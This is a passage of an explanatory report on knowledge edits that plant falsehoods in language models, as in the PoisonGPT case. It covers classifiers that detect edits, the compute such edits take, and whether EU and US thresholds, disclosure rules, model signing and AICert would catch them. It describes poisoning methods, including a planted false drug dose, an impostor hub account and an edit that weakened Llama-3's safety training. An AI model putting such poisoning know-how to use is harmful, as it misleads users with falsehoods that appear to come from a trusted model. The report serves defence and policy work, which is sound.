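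The table shows F1 scores for GPT-J, in percent. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged facts that had been edited, with recall, the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. MALMEN is a mass-editing method that, like MEND, trains an auxiliary network.

| Editing method | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 |

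A control classifier trained on the same facts using an unedited model did no better than chance, which shows that the signal comes from the editing and not from the choice of facts. The control does not measure how often the finished detector flags facts in a clean model.

The classifier's 98.6% precision and 97.4% recall for ROME on zsRE allow a rough estimate of its false alarm rate. If the test set contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited ones. At that rate, it would raise about 140 false alarms on a list of 10,000 medical questions that included one planted dose. That might be few enough to check by hand, but other editing methods would produce more.

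The detector worked almost as well on instruction-tuned versions of the same models. In GPT-2 XL, the F1 score for ROME edits on zsRE was 95% with tuning and 96.6% without. The researchers edited models that were already tuned, so the test doesn't show whether an edit can still be detected if the model is tuned afterward. They also assumed that the inspector knows which editing method was used, and left to future work the question of whether a model has been edited at all.

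Baser and colleagues detect edits without training a classifier, by using the fact that the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. An edit is fitted to the usual split of the subject's name, and the old answer often returns when the name is split differently. If the model's answer changes too often across splits, the detector labels the fact as edited. Across five models and six editing and unlearning methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, its average F1 score was 84.2%. The detector's top five candidates for the original answer included the correct one in 74.5% of cases.

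This method needs no reference weights or examples of edited facts, so it is the most practical of these detectors for someone who suspects a particular claim. But unusual splits can change an unedited model's answer too, which may cause false alarms. The main evaluation excludes falsehoods planted by fine-tuning.

### Can a detector tell a correction from a falsehood?

*Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests classifiers that sort edits by purpose. The classifiers had to distinguish ordinary factual updates from four harmful types of edit, including misinformation and bias, and from unedited facts. Their average F1 score was 0.745. The study used three editing methods, but not ROME or MEMIT.

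Much of this success may come from recognising the content of the edits. One classifier used only the text of the question and answer, without hidden states or probabilities. For one of the editing methods, it scored between 0.75 and 0.82 in the four models, while the best classifier for each model scored between 0.82 and 0.86. In Qwen2.5-7B, the text-only classifier was the best. The factual updates also came from a different dataset than the harmful edits, so differences in style could have helped the classifiers tell them apart. A classifier that relies on wording can recognise an offensive sentence but may miss a false drug dose, which can look exactly like a true one.

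### What a hub or a careful user could do now

A user can check that a model is unmodified by comparing its hash with the developer's. The developer's hash has to come from the developer's own page, because a lookalike page can show an accurate hash of the altered file. Signed releases would make this check more dependable.

A hub could go further and, whenever an uploader names a parent model that the hub also hosts, subtract the parent's weights from the uploaded model's. For GPT-J at 16-bit precision, this means reading two sets of files, each about 12 gigabytes, and finding the rank of any differences. The comparison would have caught PoisonGPT, which was presented as GPT-J but differed from it in one MLP matrix. The hub could also catch a model falsely described as a converted or quantised copy if it could repeat the conversion and got a different result.

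For models openly described as fine-tuned, the hub could check whether the changes match the description. An isolated low-rank change in a few middle layers would be odd in a model supposedly trained on thousands of legal documents, and would justify a closer look. If training has also changed those layers, the inspector must rely on techniques that researchers have tested mostly on models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, with known editing methods and often a list of suspect facts. Inspectors can't yet use these techniques to reliably tell whether a fine-tuned model from an unknown account also contains a planted falsehood.

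## Would a rule based on training compute catch an edit?

Existing compute thresholds are far too high to cover a knowledge edit. The European Commission would normally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new model only if the modification used enough computation. Inserting 10,000 falsehoods into GPT-J takes less than a thousandth of that amount, and a single ROME edit takes less than a millionth. US state laws set even higher thresholds.

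### How much computation an edit takes

GPT-J's model card gives its training compute as 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. A standard approximation, six operations per parameter for each token of training text, gives nearly the same figure. With *P* parameters and *D* tokens, the total is

$$F \approx 6PD = 6 \times (6.05\times10^{9}) \times (4.02\times10^{11}) \approx 1.46\times10^{22}$$

Papers on editing usually report running times instead of operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a formula for converting one into the other:

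$$F = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

*N* is the number of processors, *L* the running time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of each processor and *U* the fraction of that speed it reaches. Meng and colleagues made 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J in 7.44 hours, or about 26,800 seconds, on a workstation with Nvidia A6000 graphics cards. One card can do at most about 155 trillion half-precision operations a second, so if it ran at that speed throughout, it would have performed about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The true figure must be lower, because real programs don't keep a processor at its peak. The Commission's worked examples assume 50% of peak speed.

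ROME took 12.29 hours for the same number of edits, or about 4.4 seconds each. At the hardware's peak speed, that is 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per edit. Counting operations gives a similar figure, 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Each edit runs up to 20 rounds of gradient descent on about 20 short texts, or roughly 7,000 tokens in total if the edit prompt is ten tokens long, and each token takes six operations per parameter.

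These running times leave out the one-off computation of the matrix *C*, which both methods need. *C* records how strongly ordinary keys use each direction. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) reports that MEMIT in practice estimates it from 44 million tokens, which takes about six hours per layer for GPT-J. For MEMIT's six layers that is about 36 hours, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the speed assumed above. The FLOP figure is probably a large overestimate, because running text through a model without training it takes only about two operations per parameter per token. At that rate, processing 44 million tokens for each of six layers should take about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

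*C* also does not depend on which facts someone edits, so one person can compute it and others can reuse it. In principle, computing it also takes far less text. The same paper shows that the formula for a single edit works with one fewer independent key than the number of entries in a key. Keys in GPT-J have 16,384 entries, so 16,383 independent keys are enough. The editing method in *LOKI* (2026) skips this step and computes what it needs directly from the weights.

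The table compares these estimates with a third of GPT-J's training compute, the level that matters most in the EU.

| Computation | Estimated FLOP | How far below a third of GPT-J's training |
|---|---|---|
| One ROME edit | at most 7 × 10¹⁴ | about 7 million times |
| 10,000 MEMIT edits | at most 4 × 10¹⁸ | about 1,200 times |
| 10,000 MEMIT edits, including *C* | at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | about 200 times |
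| A third of GPT-J's training | 5 × 10²¹ | – |

The estimates of editing compute could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. The Commission allows providers an error of 30% when they estimate training compute. For GPT-J, that margin is about a thousand times the compute used for the 10,000 MEMIT edits.

### The one-third criterion

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The Act doesn't specify when a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified version. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modifier makes a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the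 original model's training compute.

A modifier may have no way to know or estimate the original figure. The Commission then substitutes a third of one of its fixed thresholds:

- **Models with systemic risk:** a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities that match the most advanced models.
- **Other general-purpose models:** a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². This is more than twice what it took to train GPT-J in the first place.

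The Commission chose a relative criterion because the same amount of new training text costs more computation in a larger model. If a modifier trains a model with *P* parameters on *D′* tokens, the ratio is

$$\frac{6PD'}{6PD} = \frac{D'}{D}$$

Model size cancels out of the comparison, so a modifier in effect meets the criterion by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For GPT-J, the threshold is 134 billion tokens. For one model in the Commission's annex, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, it is 12 trillion. A ROME edit processes about 7,000 tokens.

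This reasoning treats a modification as more training on more data, which the Commission describes as the typical case. That describes fine-tuning but not a method that computes a weight change from one sentence. But the criterion also misses falsehoods planted by fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages to plant one false fact firmly. If each text had 1,000 tokens, the total would be 80 million. Reaching the threshold would take about 1,700 times as many, even for a model trained on as little text as GPT-J.

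The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It expects more to qualify as people use more compute to modify models. That is reasonable for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it is no reason to expect edits to require more compute.

The criterion seems not to have changed in 2026. That year's main amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed rules for high-risk AI systems and banned some uses of AI. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the amendment's changes, and none are to the rules for people who modify models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has since published answers to common questions. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that, according to these answers, a modifier's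 duties depend on the level of modification and on who controls the result. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach their duties.

### Is one false fact a "significant change"?

Compute is only an indicator, so the Commission could in principle apply the underlying test directly. A typical edit would not meet that test either. GPT-J with a false fact about the moon can still do the same range of tasks, so its generality has not changed. Its capabilities have barely changed either, judging by the small differences in benchmark scores after single edits to other models.

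It is less obvious whether a false drug dose would count as a systemic risk, because it could harm people and the Act's definition mentions harm to public health and to society as a whole. But the definition covers only risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model can give the wrong dose without them.

Other edits could pass the test while using very little compute. The 10,000 AlphaEdit edits that ruined LLaMA3-8B's MMLU score in Suresh and Hariharan's study surely changed its capabilities significantly, so a botched set of edits meets the test more easily than a successful one. An edit like the one Han and colleagues used to weaken Llama-3's safety training could also change the systemic risk posed by one of the most capable open-weight models, for example by making it willing to help with a cyberattack.

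It is unclear whether the Commission would act in such a case. The guidelines call the one-third figure indicative and say the Commission will assess individual cases. They explicitly allow exceptions on both sides of the compute threshold for whether a model counts as general-purpose, but include no such passage for modifiers. The Commission's *General FAQ* is stricter, and says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither document is legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

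PoisonGPT would fall outside these rules for a simpler reason, which is that its base model, GPT-J, would not count as general-purpose. The Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is training compute above 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. GPT-J can generate language, but it was trained with about a seventh of that compute. The Commission can still, exceptionally, treat a smaller model as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. GPT-J might have met that condition when EleutherAI released it in 2021, but it would be hard to argue that it does now.

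The Commission's earlier draft would have come closer to covering an edit to GPT-J. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) discusses this draft, which treated 10²² FLOP of training compute as the sign of a general-purpose model. GPT-J is just above that. The Commission raised the figure because the smaller models among its examples were non-commercial research projects, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The draft also had a lower threshold for modifications. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* gives it as roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, still about 800 times the compute needed for 10,000 MEMIT edits.

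### Who is responsible below the threshold?

Hacker and Holweg point out that if the Act's duties fall only on original providers, someone else could fine-tune a powerful model on hateful text and release the result with no duty to assess the risks. The one-third criterion extends duties to those who modify a model only when the modification is very large. Nobody therefore has a duty under the Act's rules for general-purpose models to check what an edit changed.

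Under the Act, a company can also become a provider without doing any computation, by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk AI system already on the market. Hacker and Holweg argue that the same should apply to general-purpose models, since a company that brands a model invites people to trust it. On that reading, a company that released an edited model as its own product could be its provider after a single ROME edit. But they add that using a made-up name unconnected to the company should be enough to avoid this. A branding rule also fits impersonation poorly, because an impostor uses somebody else's name, as Mithril did on its lookalike page.

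### Thresholds in California and New York

American legislators have used compute thresholds mainly to identify the developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The duties fall on developers who have used that much computing power themselves or intend to, so someone who edits another company's model does not take on that company's duties, however large the model is.

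New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. A knowledge edit is not distillation, and renting one graphics card for 7.44 hours probably costs less than $10.

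SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, addressed modifications more directly. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have counted as the developer of a new covered model. That compute threshold is 30% of the bill's threshold for original models, close to the one-third ratio the Commission later chose.

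Unlike the EU's approach, the bill left the original developer responsible for copies modified with less compute than the threshold. These copies still counted as derivatives of the original, and the developer had to take reasonable care that they did not create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". But critical harm meant events such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, so the bill would not have covered a typical false fact. It also would not have covered GPT-J, whose training used several thousand times less compute than the bill required for coverage.

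The next table shows how far each threshold is above the estimated cost of 10,000 MEMIT edits, not counting *C*.

| Threshold | Operations | Multiple of 10,000 MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|
| EU: a third of GPT-J's training compute | 5 × 10²¹ | 1,200 |
| EU: fallback for general-purpose models | 3.3 × 10²² | 8,000 |
| EU: fallback for models with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 800,000 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed): fine-tuning | 3 × 10²⁵ | 7 million |
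| SB 53: frontier models | 10²⁶ | 24 million |

### The case for compute thresholds

Compute thresholds are meant to find models that may have new and dangerous capabilities. Capabilities generally grow with training compute, so none of this shows that the thresholds are a bad idea. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but notes that it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

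Developers can also tell before training starts whether a model will cross a compute threshold, because a large training run takes months of planning and a lot of hardware. The Act therefore requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be before training ends. Testing the finished model's capabilities would happen later and cost more.

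A high threshold also exempts people who make small changes. Model hubs host hundreds of thousands of language models, many of them fine-tuned by individuals and small companies. Most of these changes are harmless, and requiring people to document and assess each one would discourage useful work. The European Commission gives this as its reason for setting the threshold so high.

Hacker and Holweg accept much of this argument. They call compute thresholds crude, but say the same of benchmark scores and parameter counts, and they value a clear line that companies can check. However, they object that the size of a modification is a poor guide to its effects. A small amount of fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in unexpected ways, and they cite model poisoning as another small intervention that does serious harm. The experiments with ROME and MEMIT support this objection.

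They propose keeping the one-third threshold but adding a short assessment of consequences. A modifier below the threshold would still become a provider if the assessment found major risks. One of their examples is a model that accuses a real person of a crime because of the news reports in its fine-tuning data. They would count that fine-tuning as a substantial modification however much compute it used, so deliberately planting such an accusation should count too.

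This would close the legal gap better than any compute figure could. Someone caught making a harmful edit could not argue that the change was too small to matter. But the modifier carries out the assessment, and somebody who plants a falsehood on purpose will not report it. An honest company might also download and fine-tune a model that already contains an edit. Its assessment would cover the risks of its own data and would probably miss the falsehood already in the model.

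### Would a lower threshold help?

To cover 10,000 MEMIT edits, the threshold would have to fall from a third of GPT-J's training compute to about 0.03%. It would then also cover anyone who fine-tuned GPT-J on more than about 110 million tokens, but would still miss someone who inserted only 1,000 falsehoods.

The threshold would have to be far lower to cover a single ROME edit. The edit processes about 7,000 tokens, so the rule would also apply to almost anyone who fine-tuned a model on more than about 5,000 words, the length of a long magazine article. A threshold that low would no longer separate risky changes from ordinary ones. A rule covering every change to the weights would be simpler and would apply to the same people.

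Either rule would still depend on modifiers to report what they had done. A weight file does not record how much computation went into it, and two files of the same size can differ by one edit or by months of training. Authorities can learn about a very large training run from other evidence, such as contracts for computing power, but an edit to GPT-J can be run on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card in an office. An inspector with the original weights could find the edit by subtracting them from the modified weights, but would then not need to know how much compute it took.

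Lower thresholds could help indirectly by putting more original developers under the rules for models with systemic risk. Those providers must protect their models against cyberattacks and theft, and good security would also make it harder for an intruder or an employee to alter the weights before release. But covering GPT-J would require lowering the 10²⁵ threshold by a factor of almost 700, which would impose the Act's heaviest duties on many small developers and research groups. The security measures would also protect only the developer's own files, not copies that other people edit.

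## Would a disclosure or provenance rule catch an edit?

A rule could require people who modify a model to describe the change, prove who published the file, or prove how they produced it. A required description depends on the modifier's honesty. A signature exposes an altered copy passed off as the developer's original, but not a false fact in a model that its modifier signs openly. Proof of how the model was produced could expose the false fact, if somebody reads the code and data used to make the model.

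We can see where each duty works by comparing three hypothetical uploaders. An honest uploader updates some facts with ROME and wants to follow the rules. A careless uploader fine-tunes a downloaded model without noticing that it already contains a planted falsehood. A dishonest uploader plants a falsehood and wants to keep it hidden.

### What EU law requires in writing

The EU AI Act's documentation duties are in Article 53. The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, requires providers of general-purpose models to:

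- keep technical documentation that covers training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The information for downstream companies matters most here, because those companies choose which model their customers will use. The Act's list of what this information must include at minimum, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers the type and origin of the training data. An honest modifier could report an edited fact as one of the model's limitations, but no item on the list specifically requires disclosing which facts someone has changed.

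Providers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to produce the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify for the exemption if it allows only research use or requires extra permission once a product has many users.

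The Act justifies the exemption by saying that published weights, architecture and usage information ensure "high levels of transparency and openness". Publishing the weights makes edits only partly transparent. An inspector who has the original weights can find an edit by subtracting them from the published ones, but a user who opens the published files cannot recognise an edit by looking at the numbers.

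Someone who modifies another company's model, and counts as the provider of the result, has to document only the modification and summarize only the training data they used for it. This is sensible, since a modifier often can't know how the original developer trained the model. But if the model is openly licensed and has no systemic risk, the modifier needs only a copyright policy and the summary of new training data. The most useful part of that summary might be the template's "Model dependencies" field, where the European Commission (2025) asks modifiers to name the general-purpose model they started from. An inspector would then know which weights to compare.

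Most people who edit a model would have none of these duties. Few modifications use enough compute to make the modifier a provider. The Act's Recital 109, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 109*, also exempts people who develop models for non-professional or scientific research purposes. The duties cover only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid for or free. The hub doesn't take on the duties either. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer who uploads a model to somebody else's repository is the model's provider.

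According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidelines imply that the original provider stays responsible for compliance when a modification falls below the compute threshold, unless the modifier sells the modified model under its own name or trademark. On this reading, the duty would fall on a developer who did not make the edit and may never learn of it, since Article 53 does not require modifiers to inform the original provider.

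If a provider does have duties, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and require a recall, and companies that build on the model can submit a complaint. But somebody first has to suspect that something is wrong.

### Does an edit leave any training data to disclose?

A ROME edit uses very little data. It needs a short prompt with its new answer, some random passages, and the Wikipedia sample used to compute the matrix *C*. A truthful summary of the data could therefore name little besides Wikipedia. If the editor reuses a *C* that someone else has computed, they may have no dataset to name.

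It is unclear whether the planted sentence counts as training content. ROME uses gradient descent, as training does, to search for its target vector, but then calculates the weight change directly. A regulator could reasonably decide that the sentence counts. But a summary of training content usually describes the kinds and sources of data, so the provider could list "one sentence written by the provider" without revealing the sentence.

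California's training-data law, AB 2013, covers more people. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the text. A "developer" includes any person who substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use. A modification is substantial if it "materially changes its functionality or performance, including the results of retraining or fine tuning". Before release, the developer has to post documentation of the training data on their own website. The law has no minimum size for the developer and no general exemption for open-weight models, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

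An edit to one fact probably would not meet this definition, for the same reasons it would not be a "significant change" under the EU guidelines. A false drug dose in a medical assistant would be more likely to meet it, because giving correct doses is part of the product's purpose.

Even after a substantial modification, the law only requires the developer to describe data. It lists twelve topics, including the sources of the datasets, the approximate number of data points and whether the developer used synthetic data. These topics suit fine-tuning much better than editing. Someone who trained a model on 40,000 invented documents, as Slocum and colleagues did, would have to report a synthetic dataset of roughly that size. That might make a reader curious, but a "high-level summary" need not state the claim that the documents were written to support. Someone who made a ROME edit might have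 almost nothing to report.

The law's future is also uncertain, because Elon Musk's company xAI argues that it violates the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement against the company while the case continues. An appeals court heard arguments on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty remained in force. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, and Popular AI reports that California would probably enforce it through the state's unfair-competition law. The Knight Institute's brief *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency laws like this one help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. That is a good reason to require summaries of training data, but those summaries would not help people find edits.

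A disclosure rule written with editing in mind would cover behaviour instead of data. It could require modifiers to list every fact they deliberately changed, with the old and new answers, whatever method they used. An honest modifier could comply in minutes, because the editing program needs that list anyway. A dishonest one would leave the falsehood out, but if someone later found the edit by other means, a regulator could penalise the false declaration without having to prove that the planted fact had harmed anyone.

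### Model cards and the "base model" field

Hubs already have a voluntary form of disclosure called the model card, where publishers describe a model's intended uses, test results and risks. According to *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025), model cards are often vaguer about training data and hardware. Users also have to trust everything on the card, because nothing prevents the publisher from lying.

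Hugging Face lets uploaders name a base model on the model card, which links the new model to its parent. If the entry is true, a hub can subtract the parent's weights from the new model's to see what changed. But uploaders fill in the field themselves, so a dishonest one can leave it blank, or name the true parent and describe the edit as ordinary fine-tuning. Naming the true parent is riskier, because the weight difference may not fit that description.

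The careless modifier is a harder case for any disclosure rule. Their model card would accurately name the model they downloaded and the legal or medical texts they trained it on, but it would not mention the inherited falsehood. People with nothing to hide can also fail to pass on a warning. Mithril, for example, left the README off its own copy of PoisonGPT.

A hub could reject uploads that lack a model card or a base-model entry. That would help honest people document their work and make comparisons easier. The hub would still have to check the entries against the weights to catch someone who lied.

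### How a developer signs a model

A hash lets a user check that two files are identical, but the user needs a trustworthy copy of the developer's hash. A digital signature solves this by tying the hashes to a cryptographic key that the developer controls. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for these signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed the format with companies including Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer.

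A model usually consists of several files, *f₁* to *f_n*, which hold the weights, the settings and the tokenizer that splits text into tokens. The signing program computes a hash *H* of each one and collects the hashes in a list called a manifest, *M*. It then signs the manifest with the developer's private key, *sk*:

$$M = \big(H(f_1),\dots,H(f_n)\big), \qquad s = \text{Sign}_{sk}(M)$$

The developer publishes the manifest and the signature *s* alongside the model. A user who downloads the files, *f₁′* to *f_n′*, checks two things with the developer's public key, *pk*:

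$$\text{Verify}_{pk}(M,s) = \text{true} \qquad \text{and} \qquad H(f_i') = H(f_i) \text{ for every } i$$

The signature check shows that the holder of the private key approved this manifest. The hash check shows that the files on the user's computer are the ones the manifest lists. If someone edits one matrix with ROME, the hash of that weight file changes and the hash check fails. The editor could write a new manifest with the new hash, but the old signature would not match it, and making a new signature requires the private key.

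The user also has to know whose key to expect. The OpenSSF format accepts keys backed by a company's certificates, self-signed certificates, bare keys and Sigstore, a service that links signatures to an online identity. Anyone can claim any name with a self-signed certificate. Whoever ran the fake "EleuterAI" account could have signed PoisonGPT with their own key, and the model would have passed a check that tested only whether the signature was valid. A safer program accepts the model only if EleutherAI signed it.

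The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends that users verify a model immediately after downloading it and again just before loading it. Developers should sign as early as possible, because an employee could alter the weights between the end of training and publication. A second signature at publication then records which version the company meant to release, and any difference between the two signed manifests has to be explained.

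### Who signs models now

The format dates from June 2025, four years after GPT-J came out, and adoption is still limited. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC. OpenSSF reports that it has also built signing into Google's model hub, Kaggle. OpenSSF names only these two hubs as examples, not Hugging Face.

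Signing models offers less protection when developers sign only some of them. The Coalition for Secure AI says signing can stop one company from passing off a model as another's, but only if the other company already signs all its models. Otherwise, a user who finds an unsigned copy of a well-known model can't tell whether someone removed the signature or the developer never signed it.

Another gap is that quantising a model changes every weight file, so the developer's signature no longer matches, even if the conversion was honest. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes that whoever makes a quantised or fine-tuned version sign it anew and pass on what they verified about the original. Users of the quantised copy would then rely on the person who converted it. A 2026 draft proposal by Sharif to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not been adopted as a standard, covers signatures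 for full-precision weights, quantised weights and a model's individual answers.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Checking a signature is a good way to detect a tampered copy of a signed release, including one changed by the hub that distributes it or by someone who broke into the hub. But a valid signature shows only that the signer approved these exact files, so the check still succeeds if the signer planted a falsehood or failed to notice one. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

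An honest modifier can sign an edited model and attach a description of the edit. A careless modifier could check the signature on the model they download, which would reveal an altered copy of a signed original. If they skip the check and the model was altered, they sign their own name to someone else's falsehood. A dishonest modifier can also sign, using a new account with no history, and accurately present the result as their own modified model.

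The coalition relies on users to hold signers accountable. Users decide which signers to trust, and they can stop trusting one who makes a false claim. This could work for a company with a reputation to lose, but an anonymous uploader can start again under another name. Users also have no reason to withdraw their trust until somebody discovers the falsehood.

The coalition's scheme lets developers and others sign claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test, as well as the identity of its files. An independent tester could therefore ask a model a list of important questions, such as ones about drug doses and emergency procedures, and sign the results together with the hash of the exact version tested. The signed results would no longer apply if anyone changed the weights, so an editor could not plant a false dose after the test and still use them to vouch for the model.

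### Tying the weights to code and data

A signature shows which publisher a file came from, but not whether the publisher made the model the way they say they did. Exposing a publisher who lied about this, as in Youssef and colleagues' hypothetical case of a doctored news-summarising model, would require proof of every step between the base model and the finished weights.

Publishing a model's code and data doesn't prove that its weights came from them. Huynh and Hardouin point out that small random differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to reproduce exactly the same weights, and that retraining a large model would often cost too much. An auditor who reran the published recipe would get a slightly different model and could not tell whether the difference came from this randomness or from an edit. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models*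 makes the same objection to relying on open source alone.

Mithril's solution, AICert, records the training run while it happens. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that can sign records with a key its owner can't extract. As the computer starts, the TPM receives a hash of each piece of software that loads, from the firmware to the training program. It stores these in registers that nobody can simply overwrite. Each new item *x* changes a register's value *r* as follows:

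$$r_{\text{new}} = H\big(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(x)\big)$$

The bars mean the two values are joined end to end before hashing. The final value depends on every item and on their order, so leaving out or replacing one program changes it. Mithril Security uses the last two registers for the training inputs and the finished weights. The TPM then signs the register values, and a user can check that the signature comes from a genuine TPM and that the values match the expected software, inputs and weights.

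The certificate would expose the edit to the imaginary news model if its maker applied ROME after the certified run, because the hash of the edited weights would not match. If the maker ran ROME during the certified run, the recorded inputs would include the editing program and its instructions. A reviewer with access to those inputs could find the planted claim quickly, since an edit request is only a line or two long. A falsehood planted through 40,000 training documents would also be in the record, but finding it would take far more reading.

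Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* states that the tool does not audit code or data for backdoors or poisoned text, so someone else has to read them. If whoever modified the model keeps the inputs secret, users see only hashes, which don't reveal what the inputs contain. Users also have to trust AICert's own software and, according to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, the cloud company whose machines run the training.

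If a careless modifier started from an altered base model, the certificate would accurately record which model they used. It would not flag the alteration, but anyone could check for one by comparing the recorded hash of the base model with the original developer's. A falsehood planted by the original developer would be much harder to trace, unless the certificates went back to the beginning of training.

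### What became of AICert

About a year after PoisonGPT, Millet's *AICert v1.0* announced an open-source release of AICert, supported by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The release was a proof of concept that covered only fine-tuning, though Mithril Security hoped to extend it to the full training process. The documentation still includes the warning "Do not use it in production!", and in February 2026 the company's product page still had a sign-up for beta testing. AICert has shown that the idea can work on a small scale, but a regulator could not require it today.

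Mithril describes AICert's output as an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into a model, such as the base model, datasets and code. An unverified list is just a more detailed model card, and someone dishonest who edits the model can leave the edit out. AICert adds a signed record from the machine that produced the model, which is much harder to fake.

*PAL\*M* (2026) describes a system for proving properties of large generative models during both training and use. It runs on recent Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 graphics processors, whose security features protect the computation, and it tracks large datasets with hashes it can update piece by piece. One aim is to prove facts about data or models while keeping them confidential. The researchers report that the system is efficient and scales well, which weakens the objection that such proofs are too slow for large models.

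A property has to be defined before a machine can prove it. A developer could prove that a model reached a certain score on a certain test, or that a training run used a certain dataset. No program checks that a model has no planted falsehoods, because the check would require the truth about every claim the model can produce.

A rule requiring proof of how a model was made would also exclude many honest people. Fine-tuners often work on their own graphics cards, which may lack the necessary security features, and no one could now certify how older models like GPT-J were originally trained. A hub could more realistically label models that come with proof, and hospitals, schools and newsrooms could insist on the label. Someone dishonest could still upload an edited model without the label, but would lose the users who checked for it.

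### Rules about conduct

Another approach is to prohibit the deception itself, regardless of method or compute. This avoids having to decide whether an edit counts as training or as a substantial modification. The table shows what several such rules require before they apply.

| Rule | What someone has to establish | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's ban on deceptive content | The model contains a falsehood and the uploader meant to deceive | The hub, on its own site |
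| Rules against impersonation, including trademark law | Users could mistake the account or model for somebody else's | The hub, or the developer whose name is being used |
| Consumer-protection law | A business misled its customers | Consumer regulators and, in the US, state attorneys general |
| Product liability | A defective product caused a kind of harm that the law covers | The injured person, in court |
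| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care and caused harm | The injured person, in court |

Impersonation is the easiest of these to establish, because a hub can compare names and pages without examining the weights. It could have closed the "EleuterAI" account on that basis alone. But a rule against impersonation doesn't cover an edited model that someone uploads under their own name.

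A ban on deceptive content covers that case, at least in principle. Hugging Face has such a ban, but it disabled PoisonGPT only after the model's creators announced what it was. Without an announcement, the hub would have to find the falsehood and show that it was deliberate. Comparing weights can reveal an edit, but not whether the editor wanted to deceive people, correct a fact or run an experiment. Removing the page also does not delete copies people have already downloaded.

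Consumer-protection law works best against businesses. A company that advertises a medical chatbot as reliable while knowing it gives false doses is a clear target. An anonymous person who gives away an edited model for free may not be a business, and may live in another country. Someone who modifies a model carelessly has deceived nobody on purpose, although a company can mislead its customers without intending to, for example by advertising checks it never made.

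### Liability for harm

The company that deploys a model is usually easier to find than the person who edited it, and the company can choose its supplier. Hacker and Holweg examine how liability would work under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software and AI. Member states have until December 2026 to write the directive into national law. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, but does have to show that a defect caused the harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in some situations, presume that a defect existed or that it caused the harm.

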